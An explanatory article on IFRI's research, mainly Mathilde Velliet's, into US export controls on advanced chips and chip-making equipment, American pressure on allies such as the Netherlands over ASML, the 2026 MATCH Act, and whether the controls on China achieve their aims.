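# IFRI on US–China Technology Rivalry, Export Controls and Semiconductors

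## IFRI's work and the American rules it studies

The Institut français des relations internationales (IFRI) is a think tank in Paris. It studies the technological rivalry between the United States and China, among other subjects, and in particular the export controls Washington uses to try to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them from Chinese buyers. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can be sent abroad. The American controls also apply to many products that Dutch, Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese firms make outside the United States. Mathilde Velliet, IFRI's main author on the subject, focuses especially on how this affects America's allies.

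### The institute and its author

Thierry de Montbrial founded IFRI in 1979. The institute says it answers to no government department. It depends mostly on private donors and counts more than 90 French and international companies and organisations as partners in 2026. In an older, undated interview on the website of SNSPA, a university in Bucharest, an IFRI representative put the budget at 6.6 million euros, with a little under 20% coming from a subsidy from the French prime minister and the rest from companies. The representative insisted that the companies did not get services or lobbying in return. Researchers sign their own work, and Velliet's 2022 study carries a notice that the opinions in it are hers alone.

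In the autumn of 2020, IFRI started a technology programme that is now its Center for Geopolitics of Technology. "Sino-American Technological Rivalry" is one of the center's six research areas. It covers the industrial policies of both powers, their partial decoupling, American efforts to rally allies and China's response.

Velliet has been a research fellow there since September 2021. Her doctorate, in American studies, dealt with US policies to protect strategic technologies from China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. She comes to the subject as a specialist on Washington, and her evidence is mostly legal texts, speeches, press reports and interviews. There is little chip engineering or trade modelling in it. Her papers on the rivalry and its effects in Europe include:

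- February 2022: *Convince and Coerce*, on American pressure on allies over 5G equipment, undersea cables and sales of chip-making machines to China.
- August 2023: *How to Curb Investments in Chinese Technology*, on new American limits on outbound investment, the money that a country's investors put into companies abroad.
- January 2025: *From nonproliferation to strategic competition*, an article in the journal *International Politics* on how the purpose of US export controls changed.
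- April 2026: *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, on the second Trump administration's campaign against technology regulation in the United States and Europe.

IFRI has also published *Funding a Rival*, on American and European investment in Chinese technology. Another paper, *China's Mature Node Overcapacity*, covers the fear that China will flood the world with mature-node chips, which are made with older processes and used in cars, appliances and industry.

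### Who designs, makes and equips

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres, and the processing capacity of those chips is called compute. No single country can produce such a chip alone. American firms such as Nvidia lead in design, while a few companies in East Asia, above all TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, manufacture the most advanced types. According to the Polish institute OSW, all the important producers of chips below 10 nanometres rely on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of chips, and a lower figure means a more advanced generation. ASML machines also make less advanced chips, and the EU's security think tank, EUISS, estimates in *Tech War 2.0* (2025) that they make roughly 90% of the world's chips. Japan is an important second source of equipment, and its company Nikon competes with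 ASML for some machines.

ASML sells lithography machines, which project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The chipmaker repeats this layer by layer until the circuit is complete. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light from an argon fluoride laser. Many of these, called immersion machines, have a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use 13.5-nanometre light.

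Velliet (2022) calls EUV indispensable for chips of 7 nanometres and below in *Convaincre et contraindre*, the French text of *Convince and Coerce*. This claim is slightly too strong, because TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, a slower and more expensive method. DUV is also still used to make chips for cars, 5G equipment and data centres. The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. In September 2024 it extended its controls to two of ASML's immersion DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i (Domino Theory, *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*). In June 2026, exports of immersion machines to China were still only partly restricted (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

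This division of labour lets several governments restrict supply. If The Hague refuses a licence for an EUV machine, a Chinese manufacturer has nowhere else to buy one. Washington has similar but less absolute control over chip designs, Taipei over advanced manufacturing and Tokyo over equipment. This arrangement also limits what any of them can do alone. Allen and Goldston (2025) argue in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, that American controls cannot succeed unless other countries change their behaviour. They cite Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, who said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe instead.

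Washington can deal with that problem by persuading other governments to impose their own controls, or by applying American law directly to their companies. The second is possible because foreign products usually contain American parts or rely on American know-how. For instance, some of the lasers in ASML's EUV machines come from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013.

### American content and American tools

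A national rule is extraterritorial when it applies to firms and transactions outside that nation's territory. The American rules in question are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. These regulations mainly cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The State Department controls arms under separate, stricter rules. A company must first determine whether its product is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, and then whether the product needs a licence for the particular buyer and destination. Many products that are subject to the regulations do not need a licence.

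Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the regulations if controlled American components and software make up more than a certain share of its total value. The limit is 25% for China and most other countries, and 10% for a handful of embargoed states, including Iran and North Korea.

Velliet illustrates the rule with a Dutch company that wants to sell an advanced chip-making machine to a Chinese factory. If controlled American parts make up 20% of the machine's value, the company can ship it without American permission. If they make up more than 25%, it needs an American licence, which it is unlikely to get for a Chinese customer. The Trump administration considered cutting the limit to 10% for Huawei and some other Chinese companies, and a senator's bill of February 2020 had the same aim. Industry objected, and the Pentagon sided with it out of concern for the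 competitiveness of American firms. Neither proposal was adopted.

The two percentages have not changed since, according to the April 2026 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. But the list of products with no minimum has grown, and it now includes much of the equipment that Velliet had in mind. Certain types of foreign-made chip-making equipment are subject to the regulations if they contain even one American integrated circuit and are bound for China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A separate clause sets the minimum at zero for certain lithography machines that will be used to make advanced chips, unless the exporting country has put them on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, according to a footnote to the clause. The rule on American circuits also has exemptions,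 which cover shipments from both countries.

So the Dutch company whose machine has 20% American content may still need no American licence. In 2022 the American share was low enough to exempt it, whereas any exemption now depends on the Dutch government requiring a licence of its own. A manufacturer in a country without such controls would no longer be exempt on the basis of a 20% share, or even a 2% share.

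The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a firm made the product, whether or not it contains any American components. Velliet gives the example of a chip that a foreign factory makes on an American machine classed as sensitive for national security, as nearly all American chip-making machines are. The chip counts as the "direct product" of American technology and needs an American licence before it can go to China.

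Her example leaves out a condition. In the basic version of the rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security now words it, three things have to be true:

1. The product comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant or essential machine that is itself the direct product of such technology.
2. The product is itself under national security controls.
3. Its destination is on a list of countries that includes China.

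The middle condition excludes many chips. A simple washing-machine controller does not come under this version of the rule merely because the factory used an American tool. Other versions are broader, and Washington has added more of these. In February 2022, the month of Velliet's study, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gathered the existing versions into a single section of the regulations. More followed with the chip controls that began in October 2022, including one for advanced computing chips that applies whatever the country of destination. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reports two more from December 2024, both for chip-making equipment, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Allen and Goldston explain that these cover a foreign machine if it contains any American-origin chip, and that a chip counts as American in origin if an American machine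 helped make it, which is true of practically every chip in the world.

The most recent change, dated 19 November 2026, is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for advanced chips sent to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of compute over the network to companies headquartered in China. As the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this rule also has no *de minimis* exception, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement. Velliet's account of the two rules still explains their logic well, but it is out of date as a guide to whether a given sale needs a licence, because the share of American content now decides far fewer of the important cases.

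### Named buyers and agreed lists

Some controls depend on the customer. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, on the grounds that they act against American national security or foreign policy interests. Huawei has been on it since 2019, and the memory-chip maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura are also on it. In December 2024 the department added 140 names at once. The committee of government agencies that manages the list has seldom agreed to removals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls*.

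A listing has a clear consequence for American suppliers, but its effect on foreign suppliers depends on the footnote beside the buyer's name. An ordinary entry affects a foreign firm only if the firm's product is already subject to the American regulations, either because of its content or under one of the general direct product rules. Three of the footnotes trigger special direct product rules, which extend American jurisdiction to many more foreign-made goods when the listed company buys or will use them. Washington devised this method for Huawei in 2020 and has since applied it to other Chinese organisations.

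The list's coverage of subsidiaries is unsettled. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the list to any foreign company in which listed firms hold 50% or more, to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted affiliates. That November it suspended the measure for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027. The bureau's online text of the regulations still includes the 50% clause, so it could mislead an exporter who reads nothing else.

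Washington makes all of these decisions by itself. The older method is to agree on a list with other governments. The main forum for doing this for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the committee through which Western states coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. It has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany, the Netherlands and France. China and Taiwan are not members. Members decide by consensus what goes on the common list. The arrangement is not legally binding, but each member undertakes to control the listed goods under its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions.

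Agreeing on export controls by consensus is slow, as one round traced by Velliet shows. The Commerce Department opened consultations on emerging technologies in late 2018, the Wassenaar members agreed in December 2019 to add six of them, including software for EUV lithography, and the American controls took effect in October 2020. She takes the two-year wait as a sign that Washington then preferred common controls to quick ones, even with Congress pressing for speed. That is a fair reading of the episode, but it fits later American policy less well. The chip controls since October 2022 cover items that are not on the Wassenaar list, and the United States imposed them alone before seeking agreement with the Netherlands and Japan. Allen and Goldston consider the multilateral system too slow and inflexible for controls of this kind.

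### Running faster and slowing the adversary

Velliet sets these instruments within a wider American policy with two aims. One is to "run faster" by investing in research and development on emerging technologies and bringing the results into defence. The other is to "slow the adversary" through export and import controls, sanctions and other obstacles to China's legal and illegal acquisition of technology.

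Allies have a part in both running faster and slowing China. The first means joint research, shared infrastructure projects and cooperation on technical standards. For the second, Washington wants allies to keep certain Chinese equipment out of their networks and their own critical technology out of China, officially so that it does not contribute to human rights abuses or Chinese military power. The United States used extraterritorial rules against the Soviet Union and Iran long before it used them against China, but the controls on China cost allies far more because, as Velliet stresses, China is one of their main trading partners. A control that holds back a Chinese chipmaker also takes a customer away from a Dutch or Japanese supplier.

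## How Washington presses its allies

Washington has to get allied governments to accept that loss, and in *Convince and Coerce* Velliet studies how it tries. For allies' purchases from China and their sales to it alike, she finds American officials using a mixture of three methods:

- Coercing means threatening an ally with a political, economic or security cost, such as worse relations, less shared intelligence or restricted access to American products.
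- Convincing means getting an ally to adopt the American view of the danger, through briefings, training, publicity and shared intelligence.
- Incentivising means making the non-Chinese option more attractive, with loans, development aid or special funds.

For most of Donald Trump's first term, the United States pressed its allies bluntly. Keith Krach, the State Department official in charge of the campaign against Chinese suppliers, later recalled that the Americans had gone around the world banging on the table and telling governments not to buy Huawei. Washington began offering money at the end of that term and did so more often under Joe Biden.

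### The American case and the allied reply

American officials mostly warned allies about espionage. A company that builds a phone network or an undersea cable can install the means of tapping it during manufacture, which is easier than adding them later, and a 2017 Chinese law requires firms to comply with requests from the intelligence services. The officials also warned that allies would come to depend on China to carry their sensitive data. They worried that Beijing could use cables to deploy underwater sensors for its armed forces, and that the best chips would strengthen the Chinese military.

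Most allies shared some of these concerns, according to Velliet, but far fewer accepted the aim of slowing China's technological development. European Commission officials wanted to reserve export controls for security matters such as terrorism and human rights, not use them to preserve a technological lead. Huawei's 5G equipment was also cheaper than that of its European competitors, Nokia and Ericsson. Some allies suspected that Washington had commercial motives, and Trump encouraged the suspicion in 2019 by calling 5G a race that America must win. American warnings about tapped cables were also awkward because Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013 how much cable tapping the United States did itself. Companies complained that American law could change overnight and make a legal sale illegal.

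### The machine SMIC ordered

In 2018 SMIC, one of China's main chipmakers, ordered an EUV machine worth $150 million from ASML. The Trump administration first looked for a legal way to stop the sale. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that American components made up less than 25% of its value, so under the *de minimis* rule Washington could not block the sale. The decision belonged to the Dutch government, which had already granted ASML an export licence.

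American officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch over the following year. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale when he visited the Netherlands in June 2019. A month later Charles Kupperman, the deputly national security adviser, told Dutch diplomats at the White House that good allies do not sell such equipment to China. He pointed out that ASML's machines cannot work without certain American components, and that the White House could restrict exports of those components to the Netherlands. That month the Americans also gave Rutte a classified report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology.

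Soon afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, and SMIC never got its machine. ASML's chief executive protested that overusing export restrictions would reduce research and innovation in the medium term.

Velliet infers from this sequence that the pressure seems to have worked. She relies on reports by Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*, which drew partly on unnamed sources. The inference is still fairly strong, because the same government had licensed the sale before the American campaign and declined to do so after it. It is much harder to tell which method worked. Rutte may have feared for ASML's supply of components, or read the classified report and agreed with it. Washington's request was also relatively easy to grant, because the Dutch government needed no new law to let a licence lapse and only one sale was at stake.

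The Biden administration then made a bigger request, pressing the Dutch to stop sales of immersion DUV machines as well, although the Wassenaar list did not cover them. Sales of DUV machines to China brought in nearly 20% of ASML's revenue in 2020. Japan's Nikon also makes immersion machines, so if only the Dutch had stopped selling them, some orders might have moved to Japan. Michiel Hoogeveen, a Dutch conservative in the European Parliament, said in 2021 that the Americans had gone too far.

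### Huawei and the rule change of 2020

Washington went beyond threats over Huawei and changed its own law. Until 2020, a Japanese or European company could often supply Huawei even though Huawei was on the Entity List. In May and August of that year, the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule, so foreign suppliers needed an American licence to sell Huawei or its listed affiliates anything made with certain American software or equipment.

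That November, Japanese industry associations wrote to their economy ministry to protest that companies that had respected the *de minimis* rule had been forced to stop their shipments without notice. They also feared, with good reason, that Washington could extend the new rule to any other organisation on the Entity List at any time, putting even lawful customers off limits.

The rule change does not fit neatly into Velliet's three methods. She defines coercion as threatening a government until it changes its decision. Here the Commerce Department regulated Japanese companies directly, and the Japanese government had no decision to make.

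The change also helps to explain the best-known success of the 5G campaign. In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G network. In July it reversed course, banning purchases of new Huawei equipment from the end of 2020 and ordering operators to remove what they had by 2027. The government said it did so because the American rule change in May would force Huawei to replace chips made with American technology, and British security experts could not vouch for the substitutes. Velliet attributes the reversal to American pressure in general and misdates it to May.

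The sequence suggests that the threats alone had done little. Pompeo had warned European governments in May 2019 that the United States might stop sending data through networks it did not trust, but Britain admitted Huawei eight months later. By the time the rule changed, however, the British government was also under pressure from Conservative members of parliament, who were in revolt over Huawei.

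Elsewhere the results varied. Ten countries, nearly all in central and eastern Europe, signed joint declarations with Washington on 5G security between 2019 and January 2021. Japan and Australia excluded Huawei, although Australia did so in August 2018, too early for the later campaign to have had much influence. Canada was still undecided when Velliet finished her study, and it announced a ban in May 2022. South Korea, Thailand and the Philippines adopted no restrictions based on a supplier's origin.

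By November 2020 the Trump administration claimed 53 countries and 180 companies as members of its "Clean Network", a coalition of states and firms that had supposedly rejected untrustworthy suppliers. This count is a poor measure of its success because, as Velliet points out, the administration was quick to include countries that had merely written their own rules on 5G security.

### Two undersea cables

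Undersea cables carry more than 95% of internet traffic between continents. American, French and Japanese companies used to build most of them, but the Chinese group Hengtong, which bought Huawei's cable business in 2019, has begun to compete. Washington tried to keep Hengtong and its subsidiaries out of two projects and succeeded in one.

The PEACE cable runs from Pakistan to Marseille via Djibouti. A subsidiary of the Chinese company Hengtong leads the project. The French operator Orange is a partner and owns some transmission capacity but no part of the cable. American officials raised the cable on almost every visit to Paris and met repeatedly with the French defence and security secretariat. They warned of espionage, dependence and the political signal France would send by accepting a Chinese-owned cable. France continued to support Orange, whose marine subsidiary brought the cable ashore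 in October 2021.

Velliet thinks the decision probably reflects President Emmanuel Macron's wish to avoid depending entirely on either China or the United States. She adds that French intelligence may have seen some value in a cable to Africa. French officials also wanted to manage the risk differently, by having many cables from different makers and French companies handling the landings, since nobody can protect a cable along its whole length. Much of this relies on a telephone interview with one researcher, Camille Morel, so the reasons for the refusal are less well documented than the refusal itself.

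In the Pacific, the East Micronesia Cable was meant to connect Nauru, Kiribati and the Federated States of Micronesia. Huawei Marine, which Hengtong had by then taken over, bid about 20% less than its French and Japanese competitors. The United States is responsible for Micronesia's defence, and the new cable was to join an existing one that the American government uses heavily. In late 2020 Washington sent the Micronesian government a diplomatic note expressing its concern. The project's backers could not simply exclude the Chinese bid, so they awarded no contract, and the tender collapsed in June 2021. Six months later the United States, Australia and Japan announced that they would pay for a cable to the same three countries.

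### Why some governments gave way

Velliet thinks the results of US pressure depended on each country's relationship with Washington and on how legitimate the American demands seemed. Both must matter, but legitimacy is hard to measure separately from the outcome, because a government that refuses a demand will usually call it unreasonable.

American control over something the other side needed is easier to observe. ASML needed American components, and Huawei needed chips that other companies made with American tools. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that control of such chokepoints gives Washington the power to coerce. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with the Cold War embargo, sets out this view and then asks whether that power is as strong as its advocates believe. Washington seems to have had little to withhold in the case of the PEACE cable,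 and Velliet reports no American offer to finance a replacement.

Reliance on American protection is a less consistent explanation. It fits Micronesia, and it fits Israel, which cancelled arms contracts with China in the early 2000s under American pressure and then tightened its export controls. But South Korea, Thailand and the Philippines are all US treaty allies, and none of them excluded Huawei.

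A handful of cases cannot settle how much American pressure influenced the allies. Washington pressed hard in all of them, and without a similar country that it left alone, it is difficult to separate the effect of the pressure from worries the allies already had. Velliet says that American efforts on 5G worked together with domestic developments. The best evidence comes from governments that changed a decision soon after a particular American act. Britain is the clearest example because it also named the act as its reason. The evidence is slightly weaker for the Dutch licence and the Micronesian tender, where the link depends on timing and press reports.

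### The forecasts of 2022

At the end of her study, Velliet wrote that new American controls on AI technology and chip-making equipment were likely, possibly within months. She expected Washington to keep building coalitions while also pressing Japan and the Netherlands directly. She thought Biden would probably offer allies more incentives, but she did not rule out a return to unilateral coercion.

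The new controls came in October 2022, eight months after she published. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in talks with Washington to restrict exports of some of their chip-making equipment. The three governments did not publish the text. Japan's controls took effect that July. In September the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, and it added older models a year later. Part of what Hoogeveen objected to had become Dutch policy within two years of his complaint.

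These predictions were accurate but not especially bold. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, had recommended in March 2021 that Washington work directly with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China both EUV and immersion DUV machines. Seventeen House Republicans had asked for similar restrictions that October, along with wider use of the foreign direct product rule. Velliet cites both documents, and she deserves credit for seeing that these demands would outlast the Biden administration's friendlier tone.

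She was less accurate about incentives. Congress had created a semiconductor fund in its defence law for 2021, open only to countries with export controls on China substantially equivalent to the American ones. The American exemptions for countries with their own controls have probably mattered more to makers of chip equipment, though these are a reward only because Washington had already claimed jurisdiction over the machines.

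### The MATCH Act

The heaviest pressure on the Dutch now comes from Congress. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill goes further than Kupperman, who only hinted at a penalty in 2019.

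The first version of the US bill covered every immersion DUV machine, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). The sponsors later scaled the bill back but kept a China-wide restriction on these machines, Reuters reported in *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

Its House sponsor, the Republican Michael Baumgartner, presents the bill as a way to close critical gaps in the controls (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). One gap is that American law forbids toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research to service restricted equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.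 Washington's complaint is reasonable, because a machine China bought before the restrictions is much less useful without spare parts and engineers. The bill would also remove a commercial disadvantage for American companies, the kind of motive allies have suspected since the 5G campaign.

The Hinrich Foundation's *The need for alliances in US tech denial strategy* (2025) argues that controls covering only some suppliers raise the reward for anyone who can get around them. This helps to explain why Washington keeps making further demands after an ally has agreed to the previous ones.

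The Dutch government objects most to the bill's extraterritorial reach, which its foreign ministry called "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that, at worst, ASML might become unable to do any business in China, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025. Servicing is also a large business. ASML's worldwide revenue from machines already installed was 3.3 billion euros in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its sales.

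Sjoerdsma also accused Washington of a double standard for still allowing some advanced AI chips to be sold to China while asking its allies for stricter controls. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports the remark, citing the Dutch news agency ANP. The criticism has some merit, since Washington considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Congress may soon weaken that criticism, because lawmakers plan to pass the MATCH Act together with another bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

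Analysts in Washington also have doubts. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea that the United States can align its allies' export controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

Dutch lobbying has not stopped the bill, though it may have helped to soften it. Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June, the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, and came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The latest version would no longer ban ASML outright from servicing restricted machines in China but would require it to get American permission, reports Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The change does not meet the main Dutch objection, because Washington would still decide.

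By July members of Congress were trying to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support, the last approval the sponsors needed. The vote should come in mid-December. As long as the act stays in the defence bill, it is almost certain to pass, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026).

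Velliet warned that American pressure on individual countries could make it harder for Europeans to coordinate their export controls. So far, however, the MATCH Act has brought some of them closer together. Sjoerdsma has worked with the European Commission, France and Germany to oppose it, and on 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise alongside Macron in Paris. The Dutch parliament has written to American lawmakers, and Jetten has announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government intends to ask Washington not to enforce it.

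## Whether limits on chips and investment achieve their aims

Controls that cost ASML and other allied companies so much business are easier to defend if they work. Whether they work depends on their purpose, which American officials and scholars disagree about.

### The dispute over purpose

Velliet argues in *International Politics* that the purpose of US export controls has changed. After the Cold War, Washington used them mainly for law enforcement and to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and related technology. They have since become a strategic tool for restricting technology transfers to China.

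Velliet asks how a perceived shift in power changes a government's decisions about who gets its technology. Scholars of international relations have long studied the reverse question of how innovation shifts the balance of power. She uses foreign policy analysis, which explains a state's policy through the people and institutions that make it, and draws on legal texts, speeches and interviews with political actors. She argues that policymakers saw China's technological progress as a threat to American leadership, rethought the link between economic and security interests, and broadened their definition of national security. This method suits a question about officials' intentions, though people who made a policy may remember it as more coherent than it was.

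A September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, strongly supports her argument. He said that the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI also points out that Washington openly lists economic interests and "US strategic technology leadership" among the aims of its controls.

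Others think the purpose is still military. In the same speech, Sullivan called export controls "a new strategic asset" that could over time degrade an adversary's battlefield capabilities (quoted in Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). The Commerce Department justified the chip controls of October 2022 by citing China's use of advanced chips in weapons and surveillance. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) finds that the underlying law has changed only modestly over 75 years. From the start, the law also covered civilian goods that could strengthen an adversary's industry and, indirectly, its armed forces.

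On that reading, even a chip for a civilian data centre is a military matter. The two sides therefore disagree more about when a military benefit is too indirect to count than about what Washington does.

The historians Krige and Daniels (2023) raise a different objection. They accept that Biden's controls were a major shift in policy but say the strategic attitudes behind them were not new. According to Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, which discusses their book, Washington already used controls during the Cold War to keep a lead over the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s it also began to worry about market shares in high technology. This history suggests that the decades after the Cold War were the exception. It hardly contradicts Velliet, because she compares today's policy with the policy of those decades.

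Neither account fits Donald Trump's second term well. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes the controls as becoming a broader trade policy tool that Washington is willing to negotiate over, and the history of the chip rules supports this description.

### The chip rules since 2022

The main changes have been:

- October 2022: The Commerce Department requires a licence to sell China chips above certain levels of processing power and connection speed, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricts chip-making equipment. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower connections, to stay within the limits.
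- October 2023: The department drops the test of connection speed and looks at processing power, both in total and relative to the chip's area. The A800 and H800 now need a licence too. Nvidia replaces them with the much weaker H20.
- December 2024: The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips.
- January 2025: The Biden administration publishes worldwide limits on AI chip sales. The Trump administration scraps them in May, before companies have to comply.
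- April to August 2025: The Trump administration blocks the H20, allows it again and then arranges to take 15% of the revenue.
- January 2026: The department starts to consider sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, case by case. Trump had announced the change a month earlier, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- November 2026: The department restricts remote access to advanced chips.

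Under the January 2026 rule, chips more powerful than the H200 still faced a presumption of refusal. An administration can change this licensing policy by itself, so some in Congress want to put a ban on Blackwell-class chips into law.

The November rule deals with a gap in all the earlier ones, which did not stop Chinese companies from training models on chips rented in foreign data centres. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports growing concern about such rentals in Southeast Asia. Besides the licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports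 that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, considers the risk of diversion from these five countries higher than normal, and that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get licences.

The rule also has an unusual origin. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the trade talks with China.

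This sequence is hard to explain by a single purpose. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would not sell the H200, and one worried mainly about the Chinese military would not accept a share of the revenue as compensation. Lutnick gave another reason in July 2025, when he said Chinese developers should become addicted to American technology. That aim requires selling China enough chips to discourage it from making its own.

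### A lead at the price of a rival industry

Early verdicts on the controls were too confident. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recalls commentators writing that sanctions had left Huawei "crippled" or "decimated". In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines. In 2024 it released the Mate 70, which runs the company's own operating system instead of Android, which Huawei had lost access to in 2019. IRIS (2025), another Paris institute, takes the phone as a sign that China is using the sanctions to build its own technological ecosystem. YMTC, the memory-chip maker on the Entity List, is on its way to a record stock market flotation, according to The Wire China (2025).

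A phone is a poor test of controls on AI chips because it needs one small processor, while a large AI data centre needs tens of thousands of big ones. Wilse-Samson explains in *High Technology Competition* that SMIC reportedly had low yields when it made its 7-nanometre chips on older DUV equipment. A low yield means many chips on each wafer do not work, so the factory needs more wafers and machine time for the same output. Controls on equipment make low yields harder to improve or make up for, because the manufacturer cannot easily buy better machines or more of them. The controls can therefore limit how much compute China has even after a Chinese company has learned to make the chips.

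DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers evidence for both supporters and critics of the controls. It reported training the model behind its January 2025 success on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first American limits. Critics took this as proof that ingenuity could make up for a lack of chips. Yet DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. IFRI's March 2025 paper on the company calls its work a significant optimisation of existing technologies more than a revolution. The model shows that the first limits had a gap and that a skilled team can do a lot with limited compute, though the team might still have benefited from more.

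Critics have a better argument about the longer term. In *Strategic Stalemates*, Liu and Lee (2026) consider the controls strategically important in the AI race but question whether they will work in the long run. A Chinese company that expects Washington to cut off its supplies has reason to buy from a Chinese maker, even if the product is worse. Those orders then pay for improvements, while American companies lose revenue they could have spent on research. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

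American controls were only one cause of that fall. In the summer of 2025, after Washington had allowed the H20 again, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing had also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and in 2014 it set up a state investment fund, the "Big Fund", to build one. If China means to replace American chips anyway, selling it more of them will not keep it dependent for long, and Lutnick's argument fails. The controls probably made China's policy easier to carry out, because they gave private Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia a commercial reason to go along with it.

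Supporters of looser controls often cite satellites, which Congress put under tighter controls in 1999 to keep the technology from China. The Foreign Service Journal reports that the American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, while European competitors gained. Their warning is fair, but the comparison starts four years before the law took effect, so the controls cannot account for all of the decline. Satellite buyers could also turn to Europe, whereas a Chinese AI company has no comparable foreign alternative to Nvidia as long as Taiwan and South Korea apply the American rules.

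On the evidence so far, the controls have held back China's production of advanced AI chips but have also made Chinese customers less willing to depend on American chips. Which effect matters more depends on how long Washington needs to stay ahead. A temporary lead may be worth losing the Chinese market if the next few years of AI development are decisive, as many in Washington believe, but it looks much less worthwhile if the rivalry lasts decades.

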